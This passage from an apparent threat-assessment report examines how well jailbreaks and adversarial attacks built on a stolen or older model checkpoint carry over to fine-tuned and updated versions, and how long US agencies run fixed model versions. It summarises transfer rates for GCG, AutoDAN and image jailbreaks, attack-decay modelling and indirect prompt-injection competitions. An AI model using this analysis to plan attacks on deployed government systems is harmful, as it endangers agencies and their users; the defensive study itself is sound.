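Jailbreaks are closer to the agency's concern. Tan and colleagues took eight open chat models with about 7 to 13 billion weights and fine-tuned each one on five public datasets covering general instructions, programming and mathematics. They then tried to get the models to answer 100 harmful requests.

When the standard gradient method, GCG, was run on the base model alone, between 9.4% and 39.6% of the prompts worked on both the base model and its fine-tuned variant. When it was run directly on the variant, between 29.6% and 70.2% worked. The averages across the eight models were about 22% and 50%, so attacks built from the base model's weights succeeded a little under half as often as attacks built from the variant's own weights. That ratio was lowest for Llama-2-13B, at 32%, and highest for Baichuan2-7B, at 56%.

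These joint rates count a prompt as a success only if it worked on both the base model and the variant. They therefore understate the attacker's success on the variant, since they exclude prompts that worked only there. They are also lower than the transfer rate would be, because GCG doesn't always succeed on the base model. However, they include fewer cases where the variant would have complied without the attack.

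Other search methods gave very different results. AutoDAN, which improves its prompts through a process modelled on genetic evolution, succeeded on 2.8% of attempts against variants of Llama-2-13B and 78.6% against variants of DeepSeek-7B. In both cases the prompts were developed on the base model the target was fine-tuned from, so knowing that two models are related in this way isn't enough to estimate the success rate reliably.

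The improved method from Tan and colleagues had success rates of 62.6% to 89.0% across eight models. With full access to the variants, GCG did worse on all eight and AutoDAN did better on four. The improved method is a better search, so its higher rates than GCG's don't mean that old weights are more useful than current ones. Someone who could run an equally good search on the variant itself would presumably do at least as well.

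The search also used four other fine-tuned versions of the same base. An attacker could make such versions too, but they may have been unusually helpful in this experiment. Two of the five datasets were for programming and two were for general instructions, so every target except the mathematics variant had a version trained on similar data among the four. For Llama-2-7B, however, the attack worked about as well on the mathematics variant (69%) as on the others (66% to 78%), so it probably didn't depend on this similarity.

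With the improved method, prompts built on a different developer's base model often worked more than 60% of the time too, which should worry even an agency whose weights nobody has stolen. The target's own base model was usually still the best source, but its advantage was smaller than the headline rates suggest. If a better search makes any public model a good surrogate, stealing the target's base model adds less.

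The models in this study were small and open, and each variant was fine-tuned on just one public dataset. A developer's full post-training would involve far more data and refusal training. The results are therefore most relevant to an agency that adapts a finished chat model to a narrow job.

### Image jailbreaks that did not carry over

Some attacks fail after even modest further training. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models that take both pictures and text. For every model they attacked, they found an image that made it comply with many different harmful requests, but these images had little or no effect on other models, even ones with the same image encoder or language model.

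They then tried pairs of models that were much more alike. These had started with the same image encoder, language model and initial weights in the connector, a small network that passes information from the encoder to the language model. The researchers attacked one model and tested the resulting image on others whose training differed in one respect. Claude 3 Opus, a language model, graded how harmful and useful the answers were. Only changes in these grades are informative, because the grades are not success rates.

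Extra training data weakened the attack but did not stop it. The grade still rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model, so the attack kept roughly a third to three fifths of its effect.

Further training on the same data weakened the attack more. This experiment is the closest to the thief's situation, because the attacker holds an early checkpoint while the developer keeps training the model. The researchers built the image on a model that had gone through its training data once. The image still had some effect on slightly later checkpoints, but after three passes the grade was only about 40%, even though nobody had trained the model to resist the image. The grade was about 30% with no attack, so about a sixth of the effect remained.

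Changing the order of training stopped the attack completely. In the model used to build the attack, the language model and the connector that feeds images into it were trained together from the start. The target had the same original components, but its connector was trained alone first, and then the two were trained together. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this is like giving the connector different starting weights. An agency might get a similar benefit from retraining the part of its system that turns documents into model input, although no one in these studies tried that.

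Images made by attacking eight very similar models at once worked almost as well on the target as on those eight, unless the target had used the two-stage training. A thief with only one checkpoint would have to create the other seven to use this method.

These attacks failed where Zheng and colleagues' image attacks succeeded partly because the two groups had different goals. Ruining a classification only requires moving the features far from where they should be, whereas a jailbreak has to push the model towards a specific kind of answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that images give the search too much freedom. They estimate that there are about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible images of the size they used, compared with at most $10^{100}$ possible GCG suffixes. With so many images to choose from, the search can easily find one that exploits quirks of one particular model. This explanation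 is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Fingerprints as a check

Fine-tuning can change how readily a model refuses, which makes counts of successful attacks in jailbreak studies hard to interpret. Model fingerprinting avoids this problem. It uses the same method as a transfer attack, but its purpose is to detect copying. A developer who suspects that someone has copied a model can search for unusual but harmless inputs that produce a distinctive response from the original, then check whether the suspected copy responds the same way.

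Wang and colleagues made fingerprints to identify which base model an image model was fine-tuned from. Each fingerprint was a picture designed to push the base model's activations just before the last layer to zero. Given that picture, a variant that kept the layers before the last one frozen would produce unusually even outputs, whatever its task. They measured unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all outputs are equal and close to 1 when one dominates. The coefficient was at most about 0.06 when the fingerprint came from the variant's own base model and at least 0.44 when it came from another.

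The method could even tell apart students of two releases of the same Google model, InceptionV3. But it failed on the traffic-sign and flower students, where the coefficient never fell below 0.839. These were the two students whose later layers had changed, so the results with harmless inputs, like those with attacks, support the conclusion that an input may stop working once a developer retrains the layers it was built to exploit.

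For language models, the ProFlingo scores that Zhang and colleagues reported for six descendants of Llama-2-7B average 0.30. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that 24.4% of GCG prompts from the chat version of that model worked on its variants. The two numbers are close partly by luck, since the descendants and the scoring were different. Still, both suggest that text from an ordinary search on one model fails more often than not on its fine-tuned relatives, even when refusals play no part.

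### Which kinds of fine-tuning reduce transfer most

Tan and colleagues made the most useful direct comparison for chat models. They fine-tuned the same eight base models on the same instruction dataset using different methods, then ran their improved attack on the results. The average joint success rate was 75% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 77% with LoRA. It fell to 67% when they added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers that people prefer. Storing the fine-tuned weights in 4 or 8 bits made little difference (74% and 76%), as did changing the learning rate or the length of training.

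Each individual rate is based on 100 requests, so sampling error alone is about four points. The gap between LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning is too small to mean much. The drop with RLHF is more convincing, because it appeared in all eight models and ranged from 5 to 13 points. RLHF was the only change in this comparison that clearly helped the defender, and the attack still worked about two-thirds of the time. Longer refusal training could well help more, but that would need its own test.

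Attack success fell most when the part of the model that the attack relied on had changed. In the flower experiment, targeted attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time after all the layers were retrained. The image jailbreaks stopped working when the connector was trained separately. Prolonged training of the connector and language model together produced the next largest reduction. Adapters and quantization seem to protect least, because they leave most of the inherited computation unchanged.

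However, a low success rate for one attack is weak evidence about how the next will do. The flower student withstood a method from 2018, but six years later a different method did severe damage to fully fine-tuned transformers. For chat models, moving from GCG to the improved search raised the average success rate from 22% to 76% on the same variants. An agency that lightly fine-tunes a chat model should expect many ready-made prompts from the stolen checkpoint to fail, but it shouldn't count on this if the thief is searching for prompts that still work after fine-tuning.

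| Study | Base and variant | What the figure measures | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Image classifiers, 15 of 16 layers frozen | Targeted success on the variant | 93% to 96% | Under 0.3% for an ordinary untargeted attack on the teacher |
| Wang and colleagues | Image classifier, no layers frozen | Targeted success on the variant | 1.1% | 37% for any wrong answer |
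| Zheng and colleagues | Vision transformers, full fine-tuning or adapters | All errors under attack, including ordinary mistakes | 93% to 95% | 51% to 67% with an older attack |
| Hu and colleagues | Object detectors built on CLIP | Share of normal performance that remains | 14% to 29% | 67% for systems that answer questions about pictures |
| Qin and colleagues | Text classifiers | Success on the child, among samples that worked on the parent | 79% | 58% with ordinary samples |
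| Tan and colleagues | Chat models, standard search (GCG) | Success on both base and variant | 9% to 40% | 30% to 70% when built on the variant |
| Tan and colleagues | Chat models, improved search | Success on both base and variant | 63% to 89% | As above |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B and six descendants | ProFlingo fingerprint score | 0.14 to 0.52 | No comparable baseline |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Vision-language models, extra training data | Grade for harmful and useful answers | 40% to 60% | 87.5% on the attacked model, about 15% before the attack |
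| Schaeffer and colleagues | Vision-language model, three passes through the data instead of one | Same grade | About 40% | 87.5% on the attacked model, about 30% with no attack |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Vision-language models, different training stages | Same grade | No transfer | No transfer from eight similar models either |

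## How quickly do model updates make an attack stale?

Most studies of fine-tuned variants compare a base model with a single later model. But a thief who keeps the same checkpoint for a year may face several new versions, and an attack that still works after one update can fail after the next. How quickly an attack stops working depends on what the developer changes in each update, which outsiders usually can't see.

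### Patches, new post-training and new base models

A safety patch is a narrow change meant to stop particular attacks, such as a reworded system prompt, an extra filter rule or a short fine-tune on known jailbreaks. New post-training is a broader change but keeps the same base model. Once the developer moves to a new base model, the deployed system is no longer derived from the stolen checkpoint.

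Someone who can query a system can often tell that it has changed. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same opinion-survey questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and 27% of the answers differed. When they asked the same version twice, 2.8% of the answers differed for March and 7.0% for June.

Finding out what changed is harder. Chen, Zaharia and Zou call the timing and method of OpenAI's updates opaque. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Over Time*, add that the company emails users about some updates but makes others without notice.

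A model can also change while its name stays the same. In February 2024 the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" switched automatically from a June 2023 version to a January 2024 one, and Liu and colleagues saw sharp changes in their weekly test scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

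New model names appear often, but outsiders can't tell from a name whether the base model has changed. Anthropic published the system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* covered the next Fable model on 1 September, and Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* covered another Claude model on 22 September. That makes at least three releases in 15 weeks. Even a small step in version number, such as 5 to 5.1, could mean anything from a light fine-tune to a new base. Government systems may also adopt new versions later than the public.

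The model's own failures might identify its base model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 small base models, from three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 collections of training data. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They then recorded how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. The pattern of failures correctly matched a model to the other model from the same base all 75 times, and 98% of the time with only 50 randomly chosen prompts.

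A thief could run this test by collecting the old model's answers on their own hardware and the new model's through its public service. At 20 answers per prompt, as in the experiment, 50 prompts would take 1,000 queries. But Chang and colleagues did not try the test on models with different post-training, which could blur the pattern. The test also can't be used on an agency's system that the thief can't query.

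### Attacks the developer has already seen

Developers can most easily patch a model against attacks they know about. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, studied an online game from 2023 and 2024 in which players wrote instructions for a language model guarding an account, then tried to talk other players' models into granting access. Players could read every attack on their own account. Owners who returned within a week of a break-in changed their defence 78% of the time. Similarly worded attacks then became 24.5 percentage points less successful against them, relative to other defenders. The players changed prompts rather than weights, so the result is at most a guide to the lightest kind of patch.

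Developers can also respond to jailbreaks that circulate in public. Chen, Zaharia and Zou took the most upvoted jailbreak from a large online collection and combined it with 100 questions that a model isn't supposed to answer. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 78% of them directly, and the June version answered 31%. GPT-3.5 barely improved, from 100% to 96%. Without the jailbreak, GPT-4's rate also fell, from 21% to 5%, so some of its improvement may have come from general caution rather than a fix for this prompt.

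If a thief builds attacks offline and has never used them, the developer has no examples to patch against. An update can still break these attacks by accident, or because broader refusal training happens to cover them.

Filters are probably the quickest part of a system to update. Piet, Chow and colleagues note in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) that retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so its safety training often lags months behind the newest jailbreaks, while a separate detector can be retrained every week. They tested a detector on human-written jailbreaks from 2023. When trained only on the first month's data, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless prompts.

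These figures show how quickly new attacks get past an old detector, whereas the thief is using an old attack against a new defence. Piet and colleagues also kept the language model fixed, so their figures don't measure the effect of updating it.

### Attacks on later versions

Liu and colleagues came closer to the thief's problem by testing ready-made attack texts on successive versions of the same models. The texts were instructions and questions altered to make a model misclassify a sentence, and they were built using other language models as surrogates. On one task, GPT-4o's accuracy with altered instructions fell from 88.9% in the May 2024 version to 88.1% in the August version and 83.0% in the November version. On four of the five tasks, the proportion of accuracy lost to the attack texts did not shrink in newer versions. Liu and colleagues conclude that OpenAI did not take these attacks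 into account when it updated the model.

Such scores need careful interpretation because an update can make an old attack look stronger without affecting the weakness it exploits. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 classified only 18.9% of unaltered film reviews correctly, compared with 87.4% and 74.2% for the versions before and after it. Liu and colleagues found that it often ignored the required answer format. Altering the instructions lowered its accuracy to 3.8%, but it would have made most of those errors without an attack.

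Chang and colleagues assembled their models themselves, so they knew whether the base model had changed between versions. Outsiders comparing commercial versions don't have this information. The team called a prompt reliable if at least nine out of ten of the model's answers were not refusals.

| What differs between the two models | Reliable prompts that are also reliable on the other model | Success of the best tenth of prompts on the other model, relative to the first | Leads of 10 to 20 points between attack templates that reverse |
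|---|---|---|---|
| Order of post-training examples | 75.0% | 99% | 2.2% |
| Pretraining run | 60.9% | 93% | 25.3% |
| Pretraining run and training data | 58.7% | 92% | 26.6% |

The 75.0% figure understates how similar sibling models are. It counts a prompt as lost if it works 92% of the time on one model and 88% on the other, although that difference would hardly matter to a thief. The success rate of the best prompts is more informative, and it was almost unchanged between siblings.

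A new pretraining run changed more, even when the data stayed the same. The best of 91 attack templates (reusable wrappers for a harmful request) remained the best in 67% of sibling pairs but only 27% of pairs from separate runs. Chang and colleagues also pretrained one model twice more with the same data, starting weights and data order. The correlation in success rates across the prompts was 0.84 between these repeats, 0.81 between ordinary separate runs and 0.985 between siblings. So retraining a base model from scratch produces a noticeably different target, even if the recipe stays the same.

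Even so, most reliable prompts carried over to models with a different base and different training data. The carry-over rate was 59% without a shared base and about 16 percentage points higher with one. A new base therefore removes a good part of what the attacker gained from the theft, but it doesn't make the old prompts useless.

These percentages may not apply directly to a stolen frontier model. The largest models in the experiment had only a billion weights, and the automatic judge often labeled refusals as compliance. The average success rate was 53% by the judge's labels, but 28% after a correction based on an audit of those labels. Real post-training also changes the data and methods, not just the order of the examples. Perhaps most important, the prompts came from public collections. A thief would search with the gradients of one particular model, and the resulting prompts may fit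 that model more closely and carry over to updated versions less often. The image jailbreaks that Schaeffer and colleagues built on an early checkpoint lost about five sixths of their effect after two more passes through the same training data.

Human attackers have produced some evidence on larger models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a public competition, found that attacks on one model often worked on related ones, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. A later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), tested instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, which is the most likely route into the agency's system. In that competition, 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the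 time, while attacks on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones.

An old checkpoint is often weaker than the updated model, so a thief would usually have to transfer attacks from a weaker model to a stronger one, which is harder. But if the new version happens to be less robust than the stolen one, the difference should help the thief.

Recent tests of newer models don't measure how often attacks carry over from one version to the next. In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) report breaking all 36 models they tested, but they ran a new search against each one. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found that Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 failed in largely different places. His team attacked each model separately through an ordinary query interface, so the differences don't show that an attack that works on one model would fail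 on the next, let alone that an attack built from stolen weights would.

### Updates that open new weaknesses

An updated model can be more robust on average and still fail on inputs where the old one resisted attack. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, using seven image classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. They treated each replacement of one classifier by a more robust one as an update. On roughly 2% to 6% of the test images, none of the attacks they tried beat the old model, but at least one beat the new model.

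In one update, the share of images that the model got wrong under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. The update made 6.30% of all images newly vulnerable and, by subtraction, made 7.20% safe. Another 34.35% were vulnerable both before and after, so the update protected only about one in six of the images that had been vulnerable.

Angioni and colleagues searched for a new attack on each model, so their results show that weaknesses can appear or persist, but not that old attacks start working again. A thief with only the old weights could not run the same search on the new classifier.

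Trying to preserve accuracy on normal images can make an updated model more vulnerable to attack. One existing method fine-tunes the new model to stay right wherever the old one was. In one update, this cut errors on normal images from 12.89% to 5.35%, but raised errors under attack from 40.65% to 84.05% and the share of newly vulnerable images from 5.25% to 40.35%. A developer who checked only for new mistakes on normal images would have missed this harm. Angioni and colleagues designed a training method that also tries to preserve the old model's resistance to attack. It avoided this damage, but across ten updates it reduced the share of newly vulnerable images by an average of only 0.18 percentage points compared with simply swapping the models.

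Language models can lose resistance too. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused jailbreaks more often than the previous version, but the January 2024 version was less resistant than the November one. The jailbreak methods refine their prompts using the target's answers, so this is also evidence that a weakness reopened, not that one fixed prompt worked again.

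### A simple model of decay

If an attack independently survives each update with probability $s$, the chance that it still works after $n$ updates is $s^n$. Its chance of surviving six updates is 53% if $s=0.9$ and 1.6% if $s=0.5$.

A thief can prepare many attacks, however. If 100 attacks each have a 1.6% chance and survive or fail independently, the chance that at least one still works is

$$1-(1-0.5^6)^{100}\approx 79\%.$$

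The thief benefits from this only by trying all 100, because it can't know in advance which one will work. Sending 100 hostile documents to an agency's system that gives no feedback might well attract attention. If the thief can send only one, the chance that it works is still 1.6%.

The attacks are also unlikely to be independent. If all 100 exploit the same weakness, a single fix stops them all, and the chance that any still work is back to 1.6%. If they exploit ten separate weaknesses, with ten attacks on each, that chance is about 15%. The expected number of working attacks is 1.6 in every case, but strongly correlated attacks usually all fail and occasionally all work. A thief therefore gains more from finding different weaknesses than from rewording the same attack. Fixing a whole class of attack likewise helps a developer more than blocking individual prompts.

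The simple formula underestimates how many attacks keep working, because some attacks are more likely to survive updates than others. If half the attacks survive each update with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, then half of all attacks fail at the first update, as they would if $s$ were 0.5 for all. But after six updates about 27% still work, instead of 1.6%, because nearly all the attacks with the lower survival probability failed early. A large drop after one update is therefore a poor predictor of how many attacks will work after several. Chang and colleagues saw differences of this sort, as the strongest templates tended to work on models of all ancestries.

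The formula also leaves out the chance that a later update makes a failed attack work again. If each update has a 5% chance of reviving a failed attack, an attack with $s=0.5$ has a 9.8% chance of working after six updates, and that chance then levels off at about 9% instead of falling towards zero. The 5% is invented, since nobody seems to have measured how often updates revive failed attacks.

A more basic problem is that successive updates don't always take the model further from the stolen checkpoint. They can when a developer keeps training the same weights, but if the developer starts from scratch each time, the sixth new model is no further from the stolen one than the first. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, 60.9% of reliable prompts stayed reliable on another pretraining run of the same data, so about 61% should still be reliable on the sixth such run. Putting $s=0.609$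 into the formula gives about 5% after six runs, but that would be the chance of a prompt working on all six models, which the thief doesn't need. The same reasoning applies to a developer who repeatedly redoes the post-training on one base.

The kind of update therefore matters more than the number. Ten releases that each restart from the same base might protect an agency less than one release with a new base, or one with training aimed at the weakness the attack exploits.

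### The missing half-life

No known study gives a half-life for attacks built on stolen frontier weights, and a figure borrowed from other attacks could be misleading. Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the same public jailbreak prompt on two OpenAI models in March and June 2023. If its success had kept falling at the rate they saw, its half-life would have been a little over two months on GPT-4 and more than four years on GPT-3.5. Neither estimate is very reliable, because each comes from a single update, and the prompt was public, so OpenAI had every chance to see it.

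A developer could fairly easily measure the half-life of attacks on its own models. It has its old checkpoints, so it could build a varied set of attacks on one of them, keep those attacks out of later training and filters, and run them unchanged on every later version. It also knows which versions share a base model, so it could separate the effect of new post-training from the effect of a new base. An outsider who has only model names and release dates can't do that.

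## How old are the model versions that governments run?

An update can only disrupt attacks on systems that have received it. If the public version of a model changes in March and an agency keeps the old one until September, the stolen checkpoint may match the agency's model exactly for another six months. Some US government systems trail the public ones by months. New models have recently reached some government clouds faster, but an agency can keep a model for a year or more after it arrives, which probably matters more to a thief than the delay in getting it.

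### From commercial release to a classified network

A US agency generally can't run a system until a senior official has formally accepted the risk. This decision, an authorization to operate (ATO), applies to a particular system in a particular setting, so approval for one network doesn't automatically cover another. A commercial model usually goes through several steps on its way to a classified network, though some can overlap:

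1. The cloud provider installs the model in a region reserved for government work. In Amazon's version, GovCloud, AWS (2026) keeps all of the model's processing inside a boundary that is physically and logically isolated.
2. The provider shows that the service meets federal security rules. For unclassified cloud services, the common process is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which lets agencies reuse each other's security reviews. AWS lists the models in FedRAMP's scope separately from its other services, which suggests that approval of the cloud doesn't cover every model on it.
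3. For military use, the service also needs clearance at a suitable impact level, the Pentagon's rating of how sensitive the data in a cloud may be. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified data, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Level 6 covers secret information.
4. The agency signs a contract, connects the model to its own data and user accounts, tests it and issues an ATO.
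5. For a classified network, the provider and the agency repeat much of this in a separate cloud. Such clouds are often air-gapped, meaning that they have no connection to the public internet, so someone has to bring the model's files across.

Since 2025, FedRAMP has been trying to speed up the second step with FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks. This route is for unclassified cloud services, so a classified system would still need its own approval.

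The later steps can involve a lot of work, as with the Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil. In Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defence official described preparing a model for the portal as "arduous". Staff have to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their security conditions, assemble data and anticipate what people will ask. While the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. AFCEA, a military communications association, reported that the Pentagon's AI chief said his office had recreated the whole service inside the department instead of connecting to it remotely.

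### How long models take to arrive

The table compares each model's commercial release with its arrival in a government environment.

| Model | Commercial release | Government environment | Available there | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | Amazon GovCloud | 31 October 2024 | 133 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | Amazon Top Secret cloud | 13 January 2025 | 207 |
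| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Amazon GovCloud | 10 November 2025 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | GenAI.mil | 31 August 2026 | 179 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | Azure Government (Microsoft) | 9 September 2026 | 62 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Amazon GovCloud | 28 August 2026 | 16 |

Amazon announced the three GovCloud arrivals in *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku models are now available* (AWS, 2024) and in notices on Sonnet 4.5 (AWS, 2025) and Grok 4.6 (AWS, 2026). *AWS First Hyperscaler to Offer Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 Frontier Model* (AWSInsider, 2025) confirms Sonnet 4.5's commercial release date. The Azure date is from *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (Microsoft, 2026).

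The lag for GovCloud fell from 133 days to 42 and then 16, but three models from two developers aren't enough to establish a trend.

AWS News Feed's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2025) gives the only date for a classified network. The lag calculated from it is uncertain because Anthropic released an upgraded model on 22 October 2024 and kept the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Amazon's Top Secret cloud received the upgrade, the lag was 83 days, not 207. The GenAI.mil figure is also somewhat uncertain, because it relies on an unnamed person who told DefenseScoop that the portal was offering version 5.4. The table has no row for Google's air-gapped cloud, so it doesn't show whether the lag there is similar.

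A list of arrivals also leaves out the versions that an environment skipped. Before Microsoft's retirement schedule for Azure Government included GPT-5.6, the newest chat model on it was GPT-5.1, dated 13 November 2025. If no other version arrived in between, the newest OpenAI model available to Azure Government customers was 300 days old when GPT-5.6 replaced it. The lag for GPT-5.6 alone was 62 days.

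An agency also isn't necessarily allowed to use a model that is available in a government region. Amazon added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to GovCloud on 30 June 2026, according to AI Radar, a site that summarises Amazon's announcements. About four months earlier, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered personnel to remove the company's products from national security systems.

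Some agencies get models before the public does. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), the NSA was testing Claude Mythos in April 2026, when Anthropic had made it available only to selected organisations. OpenAI was also arranging government access to a restricted cybersecurity model. Testing a model is different from relying on it for daily work, but one government office can have newer models than the public while another is months behind.

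### The Pentagon's 30-day target

In January 2026, the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, set out to shorten these delays. In its AI strategy, the department objects to working with models that are "months or years old" and directs its AI office to get the latest models into use within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). The strategy makes speed of delivery a "primary procurement criterion". It also calls for ATO reciprocity, which means accepting an approval given by another part of the department, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law.

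The first additions to GenAI.mil took much longer than 30 days. The portal opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, which the War Department (2025) called the first of several models. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that it would take part (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), and in June a company official expected a launch in early July. ChatGPT Mil went live on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. Grok was added the same day, though Pentagon leaders had promised it for "early 2026", according to an article carried by JTNC, a military networking centre.

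By then GPT-5.6 had been public for 53 days, so the department had already missed the 30-day target for that model. DefenseScoop's source said it would arrive "soon". Later versions may well arrive faster, since much of the time before the first launch went into building and checking an environment that the department can reuse. The strategy was also less than eight months old. Still, the 30 days is better read as a goal than as the actual age of the Pentagon's models.

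Other efforts concentrate on the paperwork. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) describes a pilot in which AI agents take over parts of the ATO process. The Army's Project Gatekeeper, which opened in October 2026, scans commercial software for security flaws and produces compliance documents. Some vendors previously waited six to eight months or longer for evaluations, which the Army says the project can cut to minutes (MeriTalk, *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews*). But scanning the code around a model won't show how the model responds to a hostile document. If an agency wants to test that on every new version, the testing could become the slowest step.

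### How long a version stays

The lag at arrival is the youngest a model can be when an agency runs it. The model then ages until the agency replaces it. Many customers want to keep a fixed version (often called "pinned") because they can test their work once and expect similar behaviour afterwards.

In Azure Government, Microsoft fixes a model's weights once it is generally available, and promises that later security patches to the surrounding software won't affect its outputs. The standard retirement date is 18 months after the commercial launch, although some models stay longer:

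| Model | Version date | Retirement date in Azure Government | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 November 2024 | 1 October 2026 | 22 months |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 18 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2027 | 30 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 15 May 2027 | 18 months |

A company that never upgrades early could be running a version as old as any agency's, because Microsoft sets the government retirement date to match the commercial one. It extends the government date only if those customers would otherwise have less than 30 days to test the replacement. Government customers have fewer new versions to choose from and less time to try them. Commercial customers typically get the replacement about 90 days before the old model retires, compared with about 30 days in Azure Government.

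The replacement for a retired model isn't necessarily recent either. GPT-4.1 was scheduled to replace GPT-4o on 1 October 2026, when GPT-4.1 would be 535 days old. Microsoft makes such upgrades automatically for some customers, if the new model is available in the same region and type of deployment. Customers with reserved capacity must switch models themselves, or their requests will fail after the retirement date.

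Suppose an agency starts using a model 62 days after its release and keeps it until it is 18 months old, or about 548 days. The model's average age while in use is

$$\frac{62+548}{2}=305\text{ days}.$$

Meeting the Pentagon's 30-day target would lower this only to 289 days. To run much newer models, the agency would have to replace them well before they are retired and repeat its testing each time.

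### What developers disclose about government variants

These dates show which version an agency could be running, but not whether its weights are the same as the commercial ones. Anthropic says it built the Claude Gov models from government customers' feedback and put them through the same safety testing as its other models. A person familiar with the product said the models can operate in top secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). Anthropic's announcement doesn't name the base model or describe the extra training, and a thief would need to know both to judge how closely a stolen Claude checkpoint matches Claude Gov.

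A defence official told Nextgov/FCW that ChatGPT Mil is "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model" and has additional security functions. That could mean it has different weights, or that it runs the same weights on separate computers with extra filters. The version numbers given to DefenseScoop are those of commercial models, which makes the second reading more likely but doesn't prove it. Grok for Government is "tailored for federal use", which could mean anything from a system prompt to heavy retraining.

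There is a stronger hint that Azure Government's models are close to the commercial ones. Microsoft suggests that government customers test a replacement model in the commercial cloud before it reaches their own, which would make little sense if the two versions behaved very differently. So an outsider may also be able to learn something about an agency's model by using the public service. Keeping the differences secret might limit this, but secrecy causes problems too.

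### Whether an old version helps the thief

The main danger of long retention is that an agency may be running weights identical to the stolen ones. Fine-tuning and updates would then not make the thief's attacks fail, although the agency's instructions, filters and documents still might. Someone who copied GPT-4.1 on its release date, for example, could have up to 30 months to search for attacks on the exact weights that an Azure Government customer was using, assuming that the government copy is unchanged.

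If a thief copies a new version on the day of its release and the agency adopts it 62 days later, the thief has two months to prepare, but the developer also has two months to notice the theft and warn the agency to skip that version. If the agency adopts it anyway and keeps it until day 548, it is exposed for 486 days. A longer approval would shorten this period if the retirement date stayed the same. But the agency has to run something in the meantime, and an older version might already have been stolen by someone else.

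Agencies also have good reasons to keep an old model. They have had time to find its failures, and an update can introduce new ones, as Angioni and colleagues found with image classifiers. But attackers have also had access to an old model for longer, and fixed weights can't benefit from new refusal training. For example, an agency that kept the March 2023 version of GPT-4 would have needed filters to match the June version's better resistance to the jailbreak that Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested.

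Isolation probably protects an old model more than its age does, because a thief has to attack an air-gapped system without feedback. GenAI.mil is easier to reach because it is an unclassified platform with more than 1.7 million users, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). Its suggested uses include reconciling supply updates and planning disaster relief, which could both involve documents from outside the department. Such documents could also carry an attack into an air-gapped system, since classified systems process outside material too.

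Isolation also has a drawback for defenders. Amazon doesn't share customer content from its Top Secret cloud with model developers, and OpenAI says that data on GenAI.mil stays inside the government environment and won't be used to train its commercial models. These protections are sensible for sensitive documents, but if an attack succeeds there, the developer may never see it and so may never train a later version to resist it. The agency itself would have to recognise the attack and find a safe way to report it.

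### Replacing a model in an emergency

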